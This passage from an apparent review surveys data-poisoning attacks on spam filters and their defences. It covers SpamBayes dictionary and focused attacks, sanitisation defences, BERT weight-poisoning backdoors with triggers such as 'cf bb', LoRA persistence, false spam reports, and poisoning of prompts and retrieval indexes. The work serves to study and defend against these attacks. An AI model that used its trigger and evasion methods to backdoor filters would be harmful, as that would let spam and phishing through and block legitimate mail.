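Nelson and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the next ham message to get the highest possible spam score. They describe the attacker's knowledge of that message as a list of probabilities, one for each word that might occur in it. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack message never lowers that word's score and does not change the score of any other word, and they use these two facts to work out the best attack message.

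The second fact is easy to check when half the training mail is spam. Robinson's formula then becomes

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + n_{\text{spam}}}{s + n},$$

where n is the number of training messages that contain the word and n_spam is the number of those that are spam. One more attack message containing the word adds 1 to both the top and the bottom of a fraction smaller than 1, so the fraction grows. Extra words can only help the attacker, which is why the dictionary attack includes as many as possible.

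When spam far outnumbers ham, a few attack messages can lower a word's score instead of raising it. With 20 spam messages for every ham message, s = 1 and x = 0.5, a word that occurs in a single ham message starts with a score of 0.25. One attack message lowers the score to 0.20, and it takes six to raise it above 0.25. A dictionary attack uses far more than six messages, so this exception makes little practical difference.

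No real message can contain every possible name and misspelling, so Nelson and colleagues simulated the ideal attack and compared it with two that a spammer could write. One used the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary. The other used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The clean mail came from the TREC 2005 corpus.

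The ideal attack soon made the filter label all ham as spam. The attack using the Usenet list made it misclassify 36% of the ham with 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000. The Aspell list did less damage, but at this poisoning rate of 1%, all three attacks lowered accuracy so much that the researchers judged most users would gain nothing from the filter.

The two word lists had about 61,000 words in common. The remaining 29,000 on the Usenet list included slang and common misspellings, which people use in email but dictionaries leave out. The poison works best when its vocabulary matches the mail the victim will receive, so dataset shift is a problem for the attacker too. A spammer with an outdated word list would miss the newest words.

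The 1% figure understates the attack's size. With 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail together, and the Aspell attack contained 7 times as many. By that count, an average clean message had about 290 tokens and an attack message was more than 300 times as long, so a simple size limit would stop such messages.

The attacker could instead spread the dictionary over about 300 messages of ordinary length. But including every word in the training data 100 times would take about 30,000 messages, three times the size of the training set. Nelson and colleagues suggest that a shorter list of frequent words might work nearly as well, and leave finding the best attack under a length limit to future work.

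### The focused attack

If the attacker knows which email they want blocked, their spam needs to include only the words in that email. The contractor in the earlier example could send spam that contains the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. By the same argument as before, it is optimal to include every word of the target email, and the messages are much shorter than a dictionary.

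Nelson and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on 20 randomly chosen ham emails, using an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They assumed that the attacker guesses each word of the target email with a fixed probability, and sent 300 attack messages. (The paper gives this as 16% of the training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets as "spam" or "unsure". With better guesses, the attack removed the target from the inbox about 90% of the time. In another test, with 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets.

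A partial guess works because the attack raises the scores of guessed words much more than it lowers the scores of the others. Suppose a word occurs in 10% of ham and 2% of the 2,500 spam messages, for a raw score of 0.17. If all 300 attack messages contain it, the score rises to 0.56. A word the attacker missed occurs in a slightly smaller share of the spam, because the attack messages add to the spam total. If it occurred in 10% of both classes, its score falls only from 0.50 to 0.47.

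Focused messages are also harder to notice than dictionary messages. The filter keeps working for nearly all other mail, so the victim has no reason to suspect anything until someone asks about the missing email.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how each new message would affect the filter before the filter learns from it. RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from mail the operator already has, trains a small filter with and without the new message, and counts how many more mistakes the filter makes on the test messages when trained with it. It repeats this with five different samples and discards the message if the average increase in mistakes is too large.

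The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks. Adding a dictionary attack message to the training set reduced the number of ham messages the small filters classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those figures caught every attack message and no ordinary spam. A single message had such a large effect because the training set held only 20 messages.

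RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because their harm falls on a future email.

The same would happen with a broader attack on new vocabulary if the operator's sample is old. The word "zoom" from the earlier example occurs in 2 of 5,000 old ham messages but in one in ten live ones. If half of the 50 test messages are ham, the chance that at least one contains "zoom" is about 1% with old mail and 93% with live mail. Even across all five samples of old mail, the chance is only about 5%. RONI's perfect score is good evidence that it would protect an operator with a recent, trusted sample, but little evidence that it would protect one with only a public corpus.

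The researchers also ran RONI only on spam, so it is unclear how often it would discard unusual ham. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) call it an open question whether a defender can use a small trusted sample to stop attackers without also rejecting clean messages unlike any in the sample.

In April 2008, Justin Mason suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that implementing RONI might be worthwhile against the less targeted attacks. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

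### Moving the thresholds

The second defence leaves the poison in the training set. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, because spam also contains ordinary words. If all scores rise together, ham still ranks below spam and only the thresholds are wrong.

SpamBayes has two thresholds, and labels a message "unsure" if its score falls between them. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the training mail, scored the other half, and set the thresholds using

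$$g(t) = \frac{S_{<}(t)}{S_{<}(t) + H_{>}(t)},$$

where S is the number of spam messages that score below t and H is the number of ham messages that score above it. As t rises, g goes from 0 to 1. They put the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95, and also tried 0.10 and 0.90. At g = 0.05, there are 19 ham messages above the threshold for every spam message below it.

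With these thresholds the filter never labelled ham as spam, however strong the attack, and it labelled only a moderate amount as "unsure". But even at a poisoning rate of 1%, it also labelled nearly all the spam "unsure", so the user would have to pick some ham out of a folder full of spam. The attack had evidently pushed the scores of ham and spam closer together as well as upwards, so they overlapped and moving the thresholds could not fully separate them.

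Moving thresholds also offer little protection against a focused attack, which raises the score of one future email and leaves most others unchanged. And they depend on a calibration sample that resembles live mail. Even without an attacker, Hakim and colleagues' detectors exceeded their false positive target twentyfold when the thresholds came from an old corpus.

### Poison that looks ordinary

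A dictionary message is easy to recognise as abnormal. Koh and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker could do with messages designed to pass sanitisation. They attacked a support vector machine trained on 4,137 Enron messages, and allowed the attacker to add 3%, or about 124 messages. The defender first discarded the 5% of each class that looked most suspicious, which is more messages than the attacker had added. They tried five measures of suspicion:

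- the distance of a message from the average of its class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages
- how badly a filter trained on all the data, including the poison, fits the message
- how much of the message the main patterns in the data leave unexplained
- the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour

The best attack raised the error rate from 3% to 24% against whichever of the five defences worked best. Its 124 poisoned messages caused about 215 extra mistakes on the 1,035 test messages. With 1% poison, one version of the attack still raised the error rate to 13%.

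To pass the last three checks, the attacker puts the poison in tight clusters. Near-copies of a strange message give each other the close neighbours that a single one would lack. A cluster also has more influence on the learned model, so the model fits it better and its messages look less like errors. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken the attack. If the messages that pass a check form a convex set (one that contains every point between any two of its members), then an attacker who can produce a given support vector machine with many different poisoned messages can also produce it with copies of just two, one labelled ham and the other spam. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy.

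The first two checks are harder to fool because 3% poison barely moves the class averages. Against these checks, the attacker treats their limits as fixed and searches for the most harmful messages that stay within them.

That search is slow if the attacker has to retrain the filter after every small change. Two of the three attacks avoid this by first choosing a bad filter to aim for. To make this filter, the attacker takes some test messages, reverses their labels, adds copies to the clean training mail and trains on the combined set. The resulting filter does badly on the test mail but still fits the clean training mail fairly well. The attacker then looks for messages that would lead the defender's training to a similar filter. The faster of the two methods took 27 seconds to reach 17% error, compared with nearly five hours for the attack that searches directly.

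Such a small share of poison can do so much harm because a support vector machine minimises a penalty that grows without limit as a message falls further on the wrong side of the boundary, so one extreme message can outweigh many ordinary ones. A learner that minimised the number of mistakes instead would lose at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy to 3% poison, at least on the training data, but finding such a filter is computationally hard in general.

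Suya and colleagues got 34.8% error on Enron with similar attacks and no sanitisation, so Koh and colleagues' checks prevented only about a third of the damage. Older attacks were much less effective against the same checks, and one caused only 10% error. Testing a defence on attacks that weren't designed with it in mind is therefore misleading.

The attacker knows the clean training mail and the learning method and chooses the labels, as in Suya and colleagues' experiments, but here the attacker also knows the test mail. The poison consists of word counts that need not match any sentence a person would write, so someone reading the training mail would probably notice it.

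The attacker may not need all of this knowledge. When Koh and colleagues changed the defender's loss function or training procedure without telling the attacker, the attacks still worked against four of the checks, but the third check, which removes messages the filter fits badly, reduced the damage considerably. An operator might therefore benefit from keeping the details of training private, though this is a weak defence if the attacker can design the poison more cautiously.

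### A separate model for the attack

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to contain the poisoned messages instead of rejecting messages one at a time. They considered an attacker who sends ham-like messages from an address already known for spam, so that the operator's system automatically labels them as spam.

An ordinary naive Bayes filter has one set of word probabilities for all spam, and the poison shifts it towards ham. Miller and colleagues allow the filter two sets:

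$$P(x \mid \text{spam}) = \beta_1 \prod_i P_1(x_i) + \beta_2 \prod_i P_2(x_i).$$

Here x_i is the number of times word i occurs in the message, and β₁ and β₂ are the shares of spam in each set. The first set starts from the known spam, and the second starts from whatever looks most like ham, in the hope that it will attract the poison. The learning method then alternates between estimating how well each message fits each set and recalculating the word probabilities from those estimates. Finally, it discards the set whose messages mostly look like ham. The method uses a statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity to determine whether a second set is needed.

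The training data consisted of 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages from TREC 2005, plus up to 100,000 attack messages. Each attack message was as long as a real spam message and consisted of words drawn at random according to their frequency in ham. When the attack arrived during retraining, the accuracy of ordinary naive Bayes fell rapidly beyond 20,000 attack messages, while the mixture stayed at about 90% throughout. A stronger attack that used only words more common in ham than in spam did not change this.

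The defence also works when the first training set is poisoned, which RONI cannot handle because it needs clean mail to start from. In that case, the defence was about as accurate as ordinary naive Bayes under weak attacks and far more accurate under strong ones.

This attack needed 20,000 messages and Nelson and colleagues needed 101, and message length explains most of the difference. The 101 dictionary messages held more than three times as many tokens as the clean mail, while the 20,000 messages of ordinary length held perhaps 1.25 times as many. The comparison is rough because the two filters count words differently, but it suggests that a poisoning rate based on the number of messages can be off by a factor of hundreds if nobody reports their length.

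The mixture defence assumes that the attacker poisons only one class and that the poison looks like ham. The experiment was also an easy case, because the attack messages came from the same kind of word model that the defence uses to detect them. Messages that copied whole paragraphs from real email might be harder to isolate, and there is no test of the defence against a focused attack.

With concept drift, the training spam would include new spam as well as old spam and poison. Miller and colleagues leave this case to future work, but expect poison to look more like ham than new spam does. That is doubtful for modern phishing in a businesslike style. The defence might discard such phishing as an attack, leaving the filter unable to recognise it. Poison made of words that are common in live ham but missing from the training ham might not look like ham at all, and so would stay in the training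 set.

### Training and test mail from one corpus

All of these email experiments draw the training and test mail from the same corpus. This makes it easy to attribute the damage to the poison, since the clean and poisoned filters differ in nothing else. But it leaves out almost all dataset shift and gives every defence a clean sample that resembles the mail it has to protect, so the results for the defences are best cases.

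A shift between training and live mail could increase or reduce the damage that poisoning adds. The formal analyses suggest that poison should do more harm when it targets words that are rare in the training mail but common in live mail. However, if a filter already flags a lot of unfamiliar ham, there are fewer messages left for poison to affect. In Jáñez-Martino and colleagues' tests, Naive Bayes trained on Enron-Spam flagged 46.8% of SpamAssassin's ham, and poison cannot add to the errors on those messages. The extra damage from poison might therefore look smaller on such mail, even though the filter performed worse overall.

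An experiment to settle this could use existing methods. Two of Koh and colleagues' attacks make no assumption about where the test mail comes from, so a researcher could poison Enron training mail to cause errors on TREC 2007 mail and compare the damage with that on Enron test mail. The third attack, which reached 24% test error, would not work as it stands, because it uses errors on the training mail in place of errors on the test mail.

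### Deleted messages and flipped labels

Most recent studies of poisoning in classical methods use data other than email. Some use "poisoning" in an unusual sense. Araujo and Costa, for instance, apply it to messages written with ChatGPT or Gemini to get past a filter, which is evasion.

*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) tests an attack on a spam filter in which the attacker only deletes or duplicates existing training messages. The attacker wants the filter to treat a chosen word as a sign of ham. The filter is a Bayesian logistic regression, which learns a range of plausible weights for each word instead of a single value. It used 979 text messages for training and only 48 words as features.

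The attack deleted 8 of the 161 spam messages containing "your" and 7 of the 39 containing "send". It also duplicated some ham messages containing each word. This attack requires access to the training files, because someone who can only send mail cannot delete anything. But sanitisation cannot find a message that has been deleted. The corpus is left with too little spam containing "send", the same kind of gap that an old corpus has by accident.

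Other studies let the attacker change labels but not messages. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests a simple version, giving wrong labels to a random 5%, 10% or 20% of training images. Random changes resemble careless labelling more than a deliberate attack. Even well-chosen label changes have limits. Koh and colleagues added test messages with reversed labels to the training set, which did much less damage than adding messages written for the attack.

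An attacker may need to change far fewer labels to alter the verdict on one particular message. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, define a data set's robustness for a given test item as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the item the attacker's chosen label. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so a fast method for large data sets is unlikely to exist, and they calculate upper and lower limits instead. In one case, changing two labels among about 1,400 handwritten digits was enough for such a classifier to label a 0 as a 4.

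To find the upper limit, they add many copies of the test item with the desired label, train a classifier and count the original training items that it gets wrong. On a set of student essays, the count averaged 4.2% of the training data with word counts as features and 3.0% with features from BERT. On film reviews, the figures were 25.4% and 16.5%. Changing the labels of those items and retraining nearly always gave the test item the desired label on the film reviews, but only about a fifth of the time on the essays.

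BERT features gave the lower figure in four of the five text collections. The figure also counts training items that a clean classifier would get wrong, and features that fit the data better reduce this count even if they make the attack no easier. The results therefore don't show that BERT features make a classifier easier to poison. For the same reason, a spam corpus that a linear filter fits almost perfectly would probably get a low figure. The lower limits were close to zero for most collections, so the true number of labels an attacker needs could be much smaller than any of these averages.

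## Poisoning experiments on language-model filters

An attacker can poison a language-model filter through its labelled mail, as with a classical filter, but also through its pretrained weights and any examples in its prompt or retrieval index. Experiments on email have concentrated on the weights. Experiments on the later stages mostly use text messages or tasks unrelated to mail.

### Weights that stay poisoned after fine-tuning

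*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) introduced attacks on pretrained language models that survive fine-tuning. The attacker publishes a doctored copy of BERT, perhaps on a site that poses as a mirror of the official one. An operator downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean mail that the attacker has never touched. The resulting filter works normally, except that spam containing a trigger such as "cf" passes as ham.

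The difficulty for the attacker is that fine-tuning happens after the poisoning and may undo it. Let L_P be a loss that is low when the model calls triggered spam ham, and L_FT the loss on the operator's mail. Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights θ a small distance η in the direction that lowers L_FT. To a first approximation, this changes L_P by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta)^{T}\,\nabla L_{FT}(\theta),$$

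where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point roughly the same way, fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, it wears the backdoor away. Kurita and colleagues therefore looked for weights that minimise

$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; -\nabla L_P(\theta)^{T}\,\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\right).$$

The second term is zero while the gradients agree and grows as they come into conflict, and λ sets how much it counts.

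They combined this with "embedding surgery", which replaces the model's embedding for the trigger with the average embedding of ten words that strongly suggest ham. The trigger hardly ever occurs in the operator's mail, so fine-tuning leaves its embedding almost unchanged. A word missing from an old corpus is vulnerable for the same reason.

### Results on Enron mail

The victim in the spam experiment fine-tuned BERT on Enron mail. To attack a message, Kurita and colleagues inserted 30 triggers, drawn from five short strings, into a text that averaged 328 words. A person would notice that many, though a filter has no reason to object. In one setting the attacker had the victim's training mail, as anyone would if the victim used a public corpus. In the other, the attacker had only Ling-Spam as a stand-in. The figures are label flip rates and clean F1, in percent:

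| Attack | Flip rate, Enron known | Clean F1 | Flip rate, only Ling-Spam known | Clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 99.0 | – | – |
| Plain training on poisoned mail | 97.1 | 41.0 | 97.3 | 41.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.4 | 98.8 | 24.5 | 68.1 |
| Gradient penalty and embedding surgery | 57.8 | 98.8 | 60.5 | 68.8 |

Clean F1 is the average of the F1 scores for ham and spam on messages without triggers. With a clean F1 of about 41, the 97% flip rates are worthless to an attacker. Given equal amounts of ham and spam, a filter that flagged no ham but let through 93% of ordinary spam would get about the same score. An attacker wouldn't need a trigger to get spam past such a filter, and no operator would install it.

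Only the combined attack on known mail produced a usable backdoor. It flipped 57.8% of the triggered spam and lowered F1 by only 0.2 points, which no ordinary test would detect. With Ling-Spam as the stand-in, the flip rate was slightly higher, at 60.5%, but the F1 of 68.8 would reveal the attack. The trigger may also have had little effect. If most of the errors were missed spam, an F1 of 68.8 would mean that about 57% of ordinary spam passed the filter without the trigger.

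Dataset shift can therefore hinder the attacker as well as the operator. The gradient penalty is meant to account for the victim's fine-tuning, so an attacker whose mail differs from the victim's prepares for the wrong fine-tuning. Shift was less of an obstacle when Kurita and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews, where stand-in data gave flip rates of 100% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. They suspect that spam is harder to attack because its signs are so strong, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

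### Backdoors in the lower layers

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) measures more clearly how much shift weakens an attack. Fine-tuning mostly changes a network's upper layers, the ones nearest the output, and older attacks put most of the backdoor there. Li and colleagues instead trained every layer of BERT to respond to the trigger, so that part of the backdoor sits in the lower layers, which fine-tuning barely changes.

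They also tried a pair of tokens as the trigger, such as "cf bb", and trained the model to ignore either token alone. Each attacked message contained one trigger instead of 30. The victim fine-tuned with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 2.5 times that in Kurita and colleagues' test, which makes a backdoor harder to preserve.

| Victim's mail | Attacker's mail | Flip rate, gradient penalty | Flip rate, layerwise, one token | Flip rate, layerwise, pair | Clean F1, pair |
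|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Enron | 20.4 | 48.4 | 72.4 | 98.6 |
| Enron | Ling-Spam | 1.6 | 2.4 | 32.2 | 98.6 |
| Ling-Spam | Ling-Spam | 85.2 | 81.2 | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| Ling-Spam | Enron | 36.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 | 99.6 |

When the victim filter was trained on Enron mail and the attacker had only Ling-Spam, the flip rate of the best attack fell from 72.4% to 32.2%. When the datasets were swapped, the mismatch did not lower the flip rate. A likely reason is that Ling-Spam is so small and narrow that an attacker can learn little from it about the variety of Enron mail. An operator who fine-tunes on broad, private mail is probably harder to attack than one who uses a small public corpus.

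Clean F1 never fell below 98.6 in these pair attacks, even with the stand-in, so it is doubtful that shift alone caused the drop to 68.8 in the earlier study. The way Kurita and colleagues trained their poisoned weights probably contributed, since plain training ruined the filter even when they used the victim's own mail.

Triggers are less effective in long messages. On film reviews that averaged 230 words, one trigger token flipped 15% of the classifications and ten flipped 55.7%. A spammer may therefore have to choose between a reliable backdoor and a message that looks normal.

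An operator can search a downloaded model for triggers. Kurita and colleagues' method adds each word in the vocabulary to a sample of messages and counts how often the verdict flips. A rare word that flips nearly every verdict is suspicious. The method exposed the triggers clearly in the models for reviews and offensive language, but less clearly in the Enron model, where the triggers were weaker. The search fails against the pair attack because neither token flips the verdict alone. Testing every pair instead would mean trying roughly 450 million combinations, since BERT has about 30,000 tokens.

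### When fine-tuning changes few weights

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many operators use methods such as LoRA, which train a small set of extra weights and leave the original ones unchanged. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) found in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that these methods also leave a backdoor in the original weights intact. In one test on film reviews, the attacker poisoned a LLaMA model using stand-in data, with a fixed sentence as the trigger. The attack worked 14% of the time after full fine-tuning, but every time after LoRA and three similar methods.

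The attacks on LLaMA were only slightly less successful when the attacker's data differed from the victim's. Their average success rate after LoRA fine-tuning was 99.5% when the attacker had the victim's data and 90.3% when the attacker used a substitute dataset.

Zhao and colleagues used the backdoor's persistence to detect poisoned texts. They trained a second copy of the suspect model on clean texts with random labels, again changing only a few weights. The copy learns nothing useful about ordinary text, so its confidence stays near 50%. But the link between trigger and label survives, so the copy still classifies texts containing the trigger with very high confidence. The system treats a text as poisoned if the copy is very confident about it.

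With BERT as the model and a rare word as the trigger, this defense lowered the attack's success rate after LoRA fine-tuning from 99.7% to 7.9%, and accuracy on clean text from 92.0% to 90.0%. With a sentence as the trigger, success fell from 100% to 17.8% and accuracy from 92.5% to 86.3%. None of the data was mail. Such a loss of accuracy would be hard to accept in a spam filter if much of it fell on ham, because two more points of error would be too many for an operator who aims for a 1% FPR.

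It takes less work to get the weights from the original publisher and compare their checksum, a short code computed from the file, with the publisher's. This rules out an altered copy, but it doesn't help if the publisher trained on poisoned text.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested that possibility by training models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the usual further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The attack most relevant to a prompted filter used no trigger and biased the model towards one product over another, or towards a false fact. A spammer could in principle publish pages that present a fraudulent shop as reputable, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether such poisoning changes a model's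 verdicts on mail.

### False spam reports

An operator can get recent spam for fine-tuning from social media. *SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo for posts in which people complain about spam texts, then extracts the texts from their screenshots. It collected 76,577 distinct messages from 2018 to 2023.

Their tests show the benefit of training on fresh data. A BERT filter trained on the old SMS Spam Collection missed 1% of the spam held back from that collection for testing, but 17% to 40% of the reported spam in the periods they list. When the training data also included reports up to the end of 2018, the filter missed less than 2% of the spam from later years. The age of the old collection explains only part of the difference, because that collection is in English and the reports are in dozens of languages.

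Anyone can post a false report. Li, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls a few hundred accounts, knows nothing about the filter and cannot change the legitimate messages it trains on. They express the poisoning rate as a share of the spam, not of all training messages. They consider rates up to 5% realistic because the real reports came from about 61,000 accounts.

In the untargeted attack, the attacker reports harmless messages as spam, with ordinary tweets as the harmless messages. The filter was BERT, and the test messages were clean:

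| False reports as a share of the spam | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 45% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 25.8% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 33.9% |

The FPR barely changed until false reports made up half of the spam, even though training a filter to treat harmless messages as spam should raise it. The FNR rose when false reports made up 1% of the spam, but then stayed about the same up to 45%. An effect of the poison should grow with the share of false reports, so the rise may come from another difference between the clean and poisoned runs. Either way, indiscriminate false reporting did little harm at any rate an attacker could plausibly reach.

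Targeted false reports had a far larger effect. To make the filter block messages that mention a certain company, the attacker inserts its name, such as "google", into harmless tweets and reports them as spam. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this a reverse backdoor because the trigger makes ham look like spam. When false reports made up 1% of the spam, or roughly 600 messages, the filter flagged up to 54% of new harmless tweets containing the name, while its overall accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points. When they made up more than 15%, the filter flagged nearly all such tweets.

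In a variation that needs no false labels, the attacker inserts the company's name into real spam and reports those messages. This attack also had a high success rate at realistic poisoning rates, and it lowered overall accuracy even less. A person who checked the reports would approve every one, since the messages really are spam. The focused attack on SpamBayes exploited the same weakness but targeted one expected email, whereas this attack affects all mail that mentions the company.

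The suggested remedy is to check spam reports against a list of well-known brands before training on them. But scammers impersonate these brands, so discarding reports that match the list would remove some of the most useful examples.

The 54% is uncertain for two reasons. The test messages were tweets with a name inserted at a random place, which look nothing like a bank's real notifications. The filter was also unusually likely to flag unfamiliar ham. Even without poisoning, it flagged 71% of the ham in a test set with more ham. A version trained with more varied ham flagged only 4%, but the poisoning tests did not include it.

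### A planted quotation

An attacker who wants spam delivered has to make the filter associate a trigger with ham, which is easiest if the attacker can set labels. Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) tested this case in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*. In their scenario, a small business buys its filter, or its training data, from an outside supplier, who is the attacker. The supplier appends a quotation to 10% of the training spam and relabels those messages as ham. The trigger does not look strange because people often end their emails with a quotation.

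The filter was an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order, trained from scratch on SpamAssassin without a pretrained language model. The prepared corpus had only 1,045 spam messages, so the poison was about 73 messages, or 2% of all the training mail. The filter then classified nearly all the test spam containing the quotation as ham.

Some of that spam would have evaded the filter without poisoning. Before any poisoning, adding one quotation got 12% of the spam through, and adding the other got 25%.

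### Number of messages or share of messages

An attacker who had to poison 1% of a large provider's training mail might need a hundred thousand messages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the training set. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents that teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

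Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to a spam filter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The curve they fitted to the success rate A, for a training set of n examples of which β are poisoned, is

$$A = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 (3%) and only about 34 in a set of 100,000 (0.03%). In a similar test, Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to get above 80% success, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

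This result is evidence against the idea that a filter can dilute the poison just by training on a huge stream of mail. But it depends on the trigger being absent from the clean data, and under that condition it also holds for SpamBayes. If an attacker gets ten messages with an invented word into the training mail, labelled as ham, Robinson's formula with s = 1 gives the word a score of 0.5/11, or about 0.05, whether the corpus has a thousand messages or a million. The number of attack messages has to grow with the corpus only when the word is common in ham.

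An attacker can fill a gap in the training mail with a fixed number of messages, and adding more mail like that already in the training set does not close the gap. The attacker's gain depends on the type of filter, because one planted word rarely decides a SpamBayes verdict, while a neural network can learn to let a trigger override everything else in the message.

Souly and colleagues measured generated text rather than verdicts on mail, so their figures of 30 or 90 examples don't predict how many would poison a particular filter. Their attacker also wrote both the requests and the answers, which for a filter means setting the labels. An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), includes an attacker who cannot set the labels. In that case, 100 correctly labelled examples caused models to misclassify up to 55.6% of the targeted texts. A smaller model, with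 770 million parameters, misclassified only 24.8%, which fits the study's general finding that larger models were easier to poison.

Later training can remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero. Examples that directly contradict the backdoor worked much faster. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the German backdoor to below 30%. User reports of spam that a backdoor let through would correct the filter even more directly, because they contain the trigger.

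The operator faces a tradeoff in choosing the learning rate. In Kurita and colleagues' tests, a higher rate helped to erase poison from downloaded weights. But a higher rate also makes poison in the fine-tuning data more effective. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 as the rate rose sixteenfold.

### A security tool with a blind spot

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) applies the attack to a task close to spam filtering. A security team uses a language model to sort alerts about suspicious programs into malicious and benign. The team adopts a fine-tuned version that does better on a benchmark, without knowing that someone has trained it to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

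The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on about 1,000 invented alerts, 85% of them benign, plus 100 malicious alerts about Alice labelled as benign. Both poisoned models classified all 100 held-back malicious alerts about Alice as benign. When fine-tuned without the mislabelled alerts, Llama misclassified 20% of the held-back alerts and Qwen misclassified 71%.

Karlsen and Eilertsen describe the result as a perfect backdoor, but their other figures suggest that the poisoned models called every alert benign, not just Alice's. Before fine-tuning, Qwen got 17.3% of the ordinary test alerts right and never called one of Alice's malicious alerts benign. After poisoning, both models got exactly 82.7% of the ordinary alerts right. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the original Qwen called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign.

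Settling the matter would require knowing how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned models caught. A spam filter needs the same check, because a high flip rate means little if the filter also misses spam without the trigger.

### Examples in the prompt and entries in an index

*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model 16 labelled examples in its prompt, planted a trigger in eight of them and changed those eight labels to the one they wanted. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version that keeps the labels correct. For film reviews, the attacker adds the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." to some of the negative examples, so that the model associates that sentence with a negative verdict.

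That attack assumes the attacker controls the whole deployment, including the prompt. A spammer might need much less control if the operator automatically takes the prompt's examples from recent spam reports. With five examples, as in the *SpaLLM-Guard* drift test, one false report would make up a fifth of them.

Attacks on a retrieval index work in a similar way. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, summarises one by Zou and colleagues called PoisonedRAG. Each planted document has one part that resembles the expected question, so that the search finds it, and another that steers the answer. Planting five documents per question gave a success rate above 90%. The task is easier for a spammer than for someone attacking a general chatbot, who has to guess what people will ask. The filter searches the index using the spammer's own message, so the spammer already knows the query.

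None of these attacks used mail, and published tests of poisoned examples or indexes on spam or phishing seem to be rare, if there are any. The scoring formula of Hakim and colleagues' CyberCane at least allows a calculation. It combines a message's highest similarity to a known phishing email with the average of its top three. Suppose a supplier's invoice has a similarity of 0.5 to each of its three nearest entries, for a score of 0.5. An attacker now gets a near-copy of the invoice into the index, with a similarity of 0.95. The average of the three rises to 0.65, and the score becomes

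$$0.65 \times 0.95 + 0.35 \times 0.65 \approx 0.85.$$

One planted entry could be enough to block the invoice, however many genuine entries the index holds. The similarities in this example are invented. The same attacker could not get phishing through by adding entries, because this index contains no ham and a new entry can only raise a score. An index with examples of both classes would be vulnerable to both attacks. Deleting a bad entry undoes the damage at once, which is an advantage over poisoning that has already changed a model's weights.

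### The two kinds of filter side by side

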